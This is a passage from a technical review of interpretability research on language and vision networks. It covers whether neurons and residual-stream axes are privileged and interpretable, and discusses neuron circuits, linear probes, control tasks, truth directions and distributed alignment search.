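Native axes in vision and hearing networks come much closer to the best alignment than those in language networks. De Varda and colleagues suggest that processing language may require reusing the same units for many purposes, from word endings to reasoning. The activation functions in convolutional networks could also explain the difference. Running the same test on the MLP neurons and the residual stream of one language model would help separate these explanations.

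Independent replication would also be valuable, because Meenakshi Khosla co-authored every study described here that found agreement between the axes of different networks, or between those of networks and brains. Network Dissection came from a separate group, but it tested whether axes match nameable concepts, not whether they recur across networks.

### What the results mean for the necessity claim

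Many units are polysemantic, but de Varda and colleagues point out that such a unit can still carry more information about one property than a random mixture of units would.

Suppose a layer has 1,024 units, and one of them has a cosine of 0.3 with each of the directions for French, computer code and poetry. This unit is polysemantic, but it carries about ten times as much of the French signal as a random axis, which typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with the French direction. A random rotation would usually remove that advantage. The unit is therefore a good starting point for detecting French, although its value alone could not distinguish French from code.

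The results affect the three versions of the necessity claim differently.

The claim that questions about single units are meaningless without a privileged basis is very hard to maintain if "privileged" refers to the architecture. De Varda and colleagues measured how well individual residual-stream coordinates match grammatical and semantic properties, and the scores differed systematically from those for random axes. The same procedure works in layers with or without an activation function, and equal scores would also have been a meaningful result.

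There is now some evidence that the native axes of trained language models are easier to interpret than randomly rotated ones, even when the architecture doesn't privilege a basis, so a researcher should expect them to have a modest advantage. Predicting no advantage was reasonable from the architecture alone, and it was nearly right because the advantage is small.

In the residual streams of these models, native units do better than random directions, at least on average. This contradicts the claim that a basis must be privileged by the architecture for its units to do better. If "privileged" means empirically privileged, the necessity claim is true almost by definition, because native axes can outperform random ones only if they differ from them in some measurable way. No result of a rotation control could refute that version, but it can't be used to rule out a layer from its architecture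 alone.

These results do not show that a typical residual-stream coordinate has a meaning a person could state. The matching score selects the best unit for each property, but most of that unit's variation can still reflect something else. To interpret the unit, researchers would also need to explain its other responses and change its value to test whether the model uses it as the description predicts.

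## Neurons in language models: what they respond to and whether circuits can be built from them

Unlike the residual stream, the MLP neurons of a language model have an architecturally privileged basis. If a privileged basis were sufficient for interpreting individual neurons, people should be able to say what each one responds to.

Neurons in recent models are slightly more complicated than the ReLU neurons described so far. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron reads the residual-stream vector x along two directions and multiplies the results:

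a = σ(g) u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x.

In Llama, σ is SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. If g = 3, the activation a is about 5.7 when u = 2 and about −5.7 when u = −2. If g = −3 and u = 2, the gate is nearly closed and a is only about −0.3. The multiplication also acts on one coordinate at a time, so the native axes remain privileged.

A gated neuron can thus have large values of either sign, and the two signs can correspond to different kinds of input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats them as separate units. When the gate is open, a is roughly g × u, so large positive values come from inputs along w_up + w_gate and large negative ones from inputs along w_up − w_gate. These two directions are nearly at right angles. A neuron that looks polysemantic because its positive and negative values have different meanings is therefore easy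 to split in two.

### What makes a neuron fire

Researchers largely gave up on interpreting language models neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give several reasons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*: neurons respond to many unrelated inputs, automatically written explanations of them often fit poorly, and the explanations change with the texts used to produce them.

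Sparse probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a concept from only a few neurons, gave more mixed results. Some neurons were dedicated to one feature, while some features were shared by several polysemantic neurons.

How interpretable a neuron looks also depends on which of its activations one examines. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the neurons of Gemma 3 4B with the units of transcoders, wider networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with only a few units active at a time. Their sorting test measured how easily an automated judge could tell apart the texts that activate different units. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder units when the texts came from the top of each unit's activation range, but their scores fell noticeably further than the transcoder units' when the texts came from the whole range. The same pattern appeared in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues,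 where some neurons had one large weight and several small ones.

A high probe score can also mislead, because a neuron can separate the test examples without specialising in the feature being tested. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the text that activated each chosen neuron most contained the phrase in close to 0 percent of cases, compared with 75.6 percent for transcoder units. Having more neurons may help. In a Gemma 4 model that divides its MLPs into many "experts" and uses a few of them per token, the figure for neurons was 20.1 percent.

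### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Each neuron has one output vector, its column of the down projection. The MLP multiplies this vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream. So a neuron that responds to many different inputs may still have only one or two effects.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs alone suggest two unrelated topics, but the neuron promotes the same name in both. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. The same neuron can still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this does not make neurons monosemantic.

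Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate the concepts within a single neuron using only its weights. If w is the neuron's output vector and U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token, then z = wU lists how much the neuron directly raises or lowers each token's score. A neuron with one clear concept should strongly affect a few related tokens and leave the rest nearly unchanged, which gives z a high kurtosis. Among neurons that earlier researchers had identified as having coherent concepts, the median had a higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in one model and 95 percent in another.

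Their method, ROTATE, turns w into a nearby vector v that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis(vU)) + 1 − cos(w, v).

The first term rewards an effect concentrated on few tokens, and the second keeps v close to the original neuron. After finding a vector, the method masks the tokens that contributed most and searches again, 50 times in all. Each result is a possible component of the neuron. Unlike a rotation control, the method rotates a single neuron's weights without changing the layer's axes.

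A search for concentrated effects could find them by chance, so Avrahamy and colleagues tested the components on text. They applied the same method to the gate weights, then had a language model describe each component and write 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that did not. A component passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others did. For 100 random neurons in each of four layers, the average pass rate was 46 to 71 percent, compared with 33 to 49 percent for components taken from sparse autoencoders and 17 to 25 percent for a random baseline. Removing one component from the weights suppressed the neuron's response to matching texts and mostly preserved its other responses.

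Although these neurons lie on privileged axes, each combines several concepts that researchers can partly separate. This is direct evidence from a full-size model that a privileged basis is not sufficient for interpreting individual units, and it is consistent with the results from toy networks.

### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

A neuron can help explain a particular behaviour without having a single meaning. Arora and colleagues tested whether a small set of neurons can explain how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has".

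Such a set is called a circuit. Each of its nodes is one unit at one token position, so the same neuron at two words counts as two nodes. The benchmark has four kinds of sentence, from simple ones such as "The parents" to ones with a relative clause between subject and verb. For each kind, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences that differed in grammatical number to select the nodes, then tested them on 40 new pairs.

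The measure of behaviour, m, is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, they replaced the value of every node outside it with that node's average over the dataset. Two quantities summarise the result:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

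Here m₀ is the value of m when every node is replaced by its average. Suppose m is 4 for the full model, 1 with every node replaced, 3.7 with only the circuit intact and 1.3 with only the circuit replaced. Faithfulness is then 2.7/3 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.3/3 = 0.1. Despite its name, completeness should be low, because a high value means the circuit left out nodes that can do the same job.

The researchers first ranked nodes with integrated gradients. This method moves a node's value in steps from its level for one sentence to its level for the other, averages the gradient of m over those steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in value. With this ranking, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores, but still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

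A different ranking method, RelP, closed the remaining gap, with about 200 neurons achieving nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same result for the current input, then computes a single gradient. It halves the gradient in gated MLPs because they multiply two quantities that both grow with the input. Doubling the input quadruples the product, so multiplying the input by the uncorrected gradient would give twice the correct total.

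That is a small number, since the model has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total for every token. Arora and colleagues found similar patterns in two Gemma 2 models. When they selected nodes without paired sentences, MLP activations still gave much smaller circuits than the alternatives.

The result removes one reason for preferring learned features to neurons, at least on this benchmark. But a small circuit can still be hard to understand, because every neuron in it could be polysemantic. Arora and colleagues therefore also examined a 500-node circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries. They generally found middle-layer neurons that tracked whether the noun was singular or plural at the subject and the preposition after it, and late-layer neurons that tracked the verb's number at the last word before the verb. One neuron in layer 17 responded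 to plural nouns across languages, including English acronyms such as "EVs" and the plural of a Russian word for "deep blue".

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then looked at how neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct contribute to answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", a model can first work out that Dallas is in Texas. Earlier work had used learned features to trace these steps in a different model, and Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in Llama's neurons.

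Their method returned 257 neurons, after they had excluded 12 that appear in every circuit whatever the task. They read automatically written descriptions of these neurons, picked 23 with particularly meaningful ones, and grouped them into six clusters:

| Cluster | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
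| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 |

To test the labels, they multiplied the activations in one cluster at a time by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every cluster except "state", and the changes fitted the labels. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" cluster, the model named the capital of another state.

Changing the activation of just one neuron from the "say a capital" cluster switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions in the dataset. A single native coordinate can therefore have a large and predictable effect on a reasoning task.

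The evidence for the complete circuit is weaker. The clusters match categories the researchers knew from the earlier study, and they chose the 23 neurons because the neurons' descriptions made sense. The explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons, about nine tenths of the total. Some labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron promotes words ending in "un". The steering results show that the selected neurons can influence the answer, but not that they are enough to produce it.

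### Whether the privileged basis explains the small circuits

Arora and colleagues hypothesise that MLP activations give smaller circuits than MLP outputs because only the activations have a privileged basis. The comparison cannot establish this, because activations and outputs also differ in other ways. Each layer has 14,336 activations but only 4,096 output coordinates, so the down projection must discard some information. The important MLP outputs are also highly concentrated in the last two layers, while the important activations are spread more evenly through the model.

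A control that randomly rotates the activations would keep these factors fixed. Researchers would choose a circuit from the rotated coordinates, replace the remaining coordinates with their averages, and rotate back before the down projection. Arora and colleagues do not include a rotation of this kind among the bases they compare.

A rough calculation suggests that an effect concentrated in a few neurons would be spread across many more coordinates on random axes. The change in m between two sentences is approximately the sum of Δhⱼgⱼ over all neurons, where Δhⱼ is the change in neuron j's activation and gⱼ is the gradient of m with respect to that activation. Rotating the axes redistributes this sum among the coordinates without changing its total. Suppose that, in one layer, the activation changes are proportional to the gradient and involve only 200 neurons. Those neurons account for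 the entire effect on the native axes, but on random axes every coordinate receives a small share, and it takes about 6,400 of the 14,336 coordinates to account for 90 percent of the effect.

If the neuron circuits are as small as reported, random axes should do much worse. A real network is not linear, so the experiment would still be worth running, mainly to measure the size of neurons' advantage. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) includes random-direction baselines in its analysis of what neurons compute. These are closer to the required control than randomly chosen neurons, which can only show that the selected neurons matter more than others, not that neurons are better units than mixtures of neurons.

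Transcoders provide separate evidence that the neuron axes are special. A transcoder's input and target output are vectors in residual-stream coordinates, so its training data don't identify the directions that belong to individual neurons. Yet Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder units had input and output directions that closely matched those of a single neuron, with cosines above 0.6 or 0.7, where unrelated directions would have cosines near zero. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these were 6 to 37 percent of the transcoder's units, depending on model size, but accounted for 58 to 83 percent of its activity.

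They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random initial weights. In most configurations, more than half of the units that appeared in both transcoders in a pair matched a neuron. The remaining units were less stable and contributed little to reproducing how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

The match between transcoder units and neurons shows that the neurons are real parts of the layer's computation, much as Yamins and Nayebi's theorem would suggest. It is weaker evidence that they are interpretable, because a transcoder might need to copy a neuron even if nobody could say what the neuron responds to. In Gemma 3 4B, the matching transcoder units were typically active only about a third as often as their neurons, so they seem to capture just part of what each neuron does.

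### How a polysemantic neuron can be useful for one task

Suppose a neuron responds equally to plural nouns and to chess terms. In a benchmark whose sentences never mention chess, its value perfectly predicts whether a noun is singular or plural, but in a chess magazine it would not. A neuron can therefore be an excellent part of a circuit for one task and still be polysemantic in general, because the task can exclude its other meanings.

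Something similar happens in the agreement circuit. The most important neuron that Arora and colleagues list at the subject noun takes negative values for plural English subjects, such as "they", and positive values, less cleanly, for plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Only the negative values matter for English test sentences.

Several ambiguous neurons can also specify a meaning together. In one prompt, Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, they found three polysemantic neurons that were active at once, but none dedicated to red. Transcoder units that combined two to four neurons represented the colour more cleanly. In this case the meaningful unit was a direction, even though the layer has a privileged basis.

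Testing neurons on varied text gives a better idea of how general their roles are. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts without choosing a task in advance. For each prompt, they found the five neurons in each layer with the most influence on the next word, then grouped neurons that often appeared together. They tested the groups on new prompts by setting neurons to zero.

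One group has six neurons in six layers and promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured its effect by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. On 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", they found the following median values:

| Change to the six layers | KL divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
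| Remove all neurons except four that are almost always active | 3.15 |
| Keep the six neurons and those four, remove the rest | 0.053 |

Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. The six selected neurons could therefore produce nearly all the relevant effect of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. Of the prompts on which the full group passed the researchers' tests, 99.7 percent ended in "an". This is good evidence that the group has a specific role across ordinary text.

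No single neuron in the group is essential. With the rest of the six layers removed, the neuron in layer 14 recovered most of the effect, lowering the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. But when all the others were present, removing it made almost no difference. Removing one neuron at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that none of them mattered. Not every group is this redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

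Such groups account for only part of the model's behaviour. Shilov and colleagues found a group of at most 128 neurons that explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of prompts, compared with 3 percent for randomly shuffled groups. For 3.3 percent of prompts, one group explained the contributions of at least 12 layers. Many of the groups complete common phrases or suppress a particular word, and few handle retrieval or computation. The method misses some groups, so neurons may explain more of the model than these figures indicate, but the figures do not show that the rest of its behaviour works the same way.

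Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested individual neurons on practical safety tasks. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. One would expect less from arbitrary coordinates, but because the researchers chose the neurons for these tasks, the results do not describe a typical neuron.

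### The case for studying neurons directly

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, defends the much stronger view that neurons are the natural parts of a network and that researchers misread the early evidence for polysemanticity. Researchers usually explain the best-known example, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, by superposition. Cammarata argues that most such neurons instead generalise across related patterns, which he calls "recursive generalization". If he is right, a neuron's triggers may seem unrelated only because researchers have not yet found what those triggers have in common.

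He supports this partly with a new study of InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers had found curve detectors. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He reports that 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret in a version with later architectural improvements but the same model size and training data. He attributes the original problem to architectural faults that overloaded the later layers, and to weak tools for inspecting them.

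If this is correct, it is encouraging for interpreting neurons, but it is also evidence against the idea that a privileged basis is sufficient. InceptionV1 applied a ReLU to its neurons from the start, so the late layers already had a privileged basis when hardly any of their neurons made sense. Other features of the architecture must have made the difference.

For language models, the argument relies partly on how few neurons are strongly active at once. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another model with many experts, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest neurons for each token in the selected experts and left the always-active shared expert intact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts raised prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

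Inneratom-ai then applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, so it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. A full account of any one prediction therefore has more parts in larger models, even though they are proportionally sparser. Sparsity by itself does not show that the remaining neurons have clear meanings.

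A neuron with one main role may also have a rare second one. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with an occasional "Tornado" mode. In reply to this work, testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in situations unlike the training data. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text but misses its rare responses could fail in those situations.

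Researchers can also train networks to have units that are easier to interpret. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes transformers trained so that most of their weights are zero, which leaves each neuron connected to only a few others instead of the thousands in an ordinary transformer. For simple behaviours, the researchers found small, separate circuits that were understandable and sufficient to produce the behaviour.

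Ordinary transformers also apply an activation function to each neuron, so the privileged basis alone cannot explain the cleaner circuits. Limiting the number of nonzero weights also favours the native axes, because a rotation usually turns one nonzero weight into several. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights has a similar effect. The limit favours the native axes in every layer whose weights it restricts, including the residual stream, where no activation function does so.

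## Directions found by supervised probes

To train a supervised probe, a researcher first chooses a property, such as the text being in French, then labels examples with and without it and fits the direction in activation space that best predicts the labels. This reverses the order of the neuron studies, where researchers start from a unit and look for what it responds to.

### How a probe learns a direction

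A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations but is not part of the network. For an activation vector x, it computes

p = σ(w · x + b),

where σ is the sigmoid function and p is the estimated probability that the input has the property. The vector w holds one weight per unit, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b, but not the network, until p is high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones. Most researchers also penalise large weights, so that the probe does not fit accidents of the training examples. They then measure its accuracy on new examples. The direction of w is the one the probe has learned.

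In the earlier two-unit layer, French adds (0.71, 0.71) to the activations and computer code adds (−0.71, 0.71). Unit 1 is 0 when a text contains both or neither, so it cannot detect French reliably. A probe with weights (0.71, 0.71) outputs 1 whenever French is present at full strength and 0 whenever it is absent.

### Why a probe needs no special axes

If a rotation R turns every activation vector x into Rx, a probe with weights Rw makes the same predictions as before:

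(Rw) · (Rx) = wᵀRᵀRx = wᵀx = w · x.

This shows that an equally good probe exists on the rotated axes, but training also has to find it. With the usual L2 penalty, training minimises the prediction error plus a constant times the sum of the squared weights. The error depends only on w · x, and rotating both w and x changes neither w · x nor the sum of squares, so if w is the best solution on the native axes, Rw is the best solution on the rotated ones. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proves this for logistic regression, the standard linear probe. It also holds without a penalty if there is a single best solution.

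An even simpler method subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. Both averages rotate with the data, so their difference does too.

An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, depends on the axes, both in a probe and in a network's own training. An L1 probe therefore favours properties that lie along a few axes, as do the sparse probes that researchers have used to find individual neurons.

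A probe that ignores the axes can need many more training examples when a single axis carries the property. Ng proves that the number of examples an L1 probe needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant coordinates. For any method that ignores rotations, it grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant coordinates in the worst case. In a simulation with 100 training examples and one relevant coordinate among 1,000, the L1 probe had a very low error, while the L2 probe did little better than guessing. Comparing L1 probes on native and rotated axes could therefore provide evidence about units. An L2 probe is equally accurate on both, so its accuracy cannot provide this evidence.

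### Parse trees in word vectors

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether a network's word vectors contain a sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was" in the tree, while "store", the word just before "was", is four links away.

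Their probe learns a matrix B instead of a single vector. It defines the squared distance between the vectors of words i and j as

d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²,

and training brings this as close as possible to the number of links between the two words in sentences that people have parsed. If the vectors rotate, BRᵀ gives the same distances as B did, so this probe doesn't need special axes either.

Hewitt and Manning applied it to BERT, an early transformer, and ELMo, an earlier recurrent network. Neither had seen a parse tree in training. To rebuild each tree, they joined the words by the set of links with the smallest total distance, then counted how many links were correct:

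| Source of the tree | Correct links (percent) |
|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors before any context | 26.8 |
| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The probe recovered three fifths of the links even from the untrained layer, so the evidence for learned syntax is the gap of about 23 points between that baseline and BERT-large. Letting B keep more than 64 or 128 of the 1,024 dimensions did not improve the results further.

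De Varda and colleagues cite this work as showing that syntax occupies a subspace that spans many native units. The probe's accuracy doesn't establish that, because it would be just as high if 64 native units carried all the syntactic information and the others carried none.

BERT's residual stream is also an imperfect example of a space without a privileged basis, because BERT normalises it after every layer with a separate gain for each coordinate. These gains cannot simply be folded into the next matrix.

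### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe trained on enough labelled examples might learn to do the task from any vector that identifies the word. High accuracy would then reflect the probe's abilities more than the network's. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring this by also training probes on random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, it gives each distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45 and uses that tag wherever the word occurs, so "ran" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

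They compared probes on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags (percent) | Random tags (percent) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large nonlinear probe can memorise nearly any labelling. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, though even the linear one memorised a good deal. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was 96.6 percent accurate on ELMo's second layer, slightly less than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4.

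*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. A random label depends only on the word, and the network's vectors usually record which word they stand for. Low selectivity could therefore be partly due to how easily a probe can identify the word from its vector.

Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning succeed when patched into a run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in another.

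Control tasks don't show whether the network uses the information a probe extracts. In his explanation of the parse-tree method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt concedes that a probe tests only whether the model encodes something "in a manner extractable by my probe". *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it remains unclear whether syntax probes detect abstract structure or statistical regularities that accompany it.

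### A truth direction and its causal test

Researchers can test whether a network uses a direction by changing the activations along it and observing the output. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) did this with directions for the truth of simple statements in the LLaMA-2 language models. Each layer in these models normalises only the copy of the residual stream it reads, so the normalisation gains can be folded into the layer's weights, and the stream has no architecturally privileged basis.

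The researchers first located the activations that affected whether the model judged a statement true. In a prompt that asked for this judgment, they swapped residual-stream vectors between a version that placed Chicago in Canada and one that placed Toronto there. Swapping the vectors at the end of the statement changed the model's verdict. They then trained probes on the vector at the closing punctuation mark, using sets of statements that each covered one topic, such as which country a city is in.

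The probes transferred to other topics in the two larger models. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95 percent accuracy. In negated statements, likely text can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of negated statements, which suggests that the truth probes were not just detecting likely text.

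Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression with the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. The two methods can find different directions even when both classify well. Suppose truth moves the activations of a two-unit layer by (1, 0), falsehood moves them by (−1, 0), and an unrelated feature adds varying amounts of (1, 1). If that feature has the same average for true and false statements, the difference in averages points along (1, 0), while logistic regression tilts toward (1, −1), the direction the feature doesn't affect.

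- The unrelated feature averages out, so the difference in means points along (1, 0).
- Logistic regression finds (1, −1), because the unrelated feature has no effect on a reading along that direction.

The second direction works well for detecting truth but poorly for changing it in isolation. Since (1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), adding this direction to an activation raises truth but also lowers the unrelated feature.

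The causal test used statements about Spanish words. The researchers added each direction to the residual stream for false statements, scaled so that it would carry the average false statement in the training set to the average true one. They subtracted it for true statements. For false statements, the effect is

(D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements),

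where D is the average probability of the answer "true" minus that of "false". If D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.5 after the change, the effect is 1.1/1.4, or about 0.79. A value of 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones.

| Training statements | Method | 13 billion parameters: false to true | True to false | 70 billion parameters: false to true | True to false |
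|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The truth probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the smaller model the causal effects of their directions differed greatly. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its direction affects the network's output.

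The direction in the last row was fitted to likely and unlikely text, with no true or false statements, yet it also moved the model's verdicts. This may be because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed. The experiment shows that a direction in the residual stream influences the model's verdicts, but "truth" may not be the best label for it.

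Learning such a direction could plausibly help a network predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones, so the truth of earlier statements helped predict later text. The network first memorised individual facts and later separated true statements from false ones along a linear direction.

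### Learning the rotation itself

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which intervenes on the network as part of the search. The researcher starts with an algorithm that the network might follow and looks for a rotation that gives one of the algorithm's variables its own coordinates.

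Their smallest example is a linear network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its hidden units mix the inputs through a 20-degree rotation:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1), the hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94), so the output is "false". Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ stores the first input and replaces it with 0.60, its value for the inputs (1, 1). If h₁ did store the first input, the output would become "true", but the sum is only 1.54, so the output stays "false". After rotating the original hidden vector back by 20 degrees, its coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. Setting the first coordinate to 1 and undoing this rotation gives the hidden vector (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, so the output becomes "true".

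In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation, so the method learns it:

1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Rotate both activation vectors by R, copy some of the source's rotated coordinates into the base, and rotate back.
3. Compare the network's output with what the algorithm would produce if the corresponding variable had the source's value.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the two agree more often, leaving the network's weights unchanged.

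Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a network that classifies whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. The correct output is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but "false" for (A, B, C, C). The proposed algorithm first computes whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. The score is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. In the first hidden layer, a learned rotation scored 1.00. The best groups of native units found by direct search scored 0.60, and the native alignment closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73.

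This network uses ReLU, so the layer has an architecturally privileged basis, but the variables that explain its behaviour lie along other directions. This is further evidence that a privileged basis is not sufficient for interpreting units. However, the comparison is somewhat biased toward the learned rotation because the direct search covered only groups of adjacent units.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a stronger test of native coordinates, in which a learned mask can select any of them. Distributed alignment search performed best, but the mask was a strong baseline, and masks over sparse autoencoder features did no better than the mask over native coordinates. Native coordinates can therefore be useful places to intervene even when learned directions are better.

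### When a successful intervention misleads

Learning a rotation by its effect on the output makes the method powerful but also gives it room to find effects that the network does not normally produce. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. It works roughly as follows:

- Unit 1 is 1 for French text and 0 for English, but later layers ignore it.
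- Unit 2 is 0 for both, but later layers would change the answer if it rose.

Copying the reading along (1, 1)/√2 from a French input, (1, 0), to an English one, (0, 0), produces (0.5, 0.5). This raises unit 2 and changes the answer, although the network never uses this route on ordinary text. A difference in means would avoid this error because it would point along unit 1, and copying along unit 1 doesn't change the answer.

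Geiger and colleagues tested their method on random networks that performed at chance. The method could not raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A high score in a very wide layer therefore needs a comparison with an untrained network, just as a probe needs a control task.

A subspace can also be mislabeled even when interventions on it have the predicted effects. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, researchers found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second rotation split the subspace almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, which showed that the model was storing the words rather than the relation between them.

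These checks matter more as methods become more flexible. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends distributed alignment search to the language model Alpaca and learns the size of the subspace as well as the rotation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains from methods that locate variables with nonlinear functions and so are not limited to directions.

### Probes compared with sparse autoencoders

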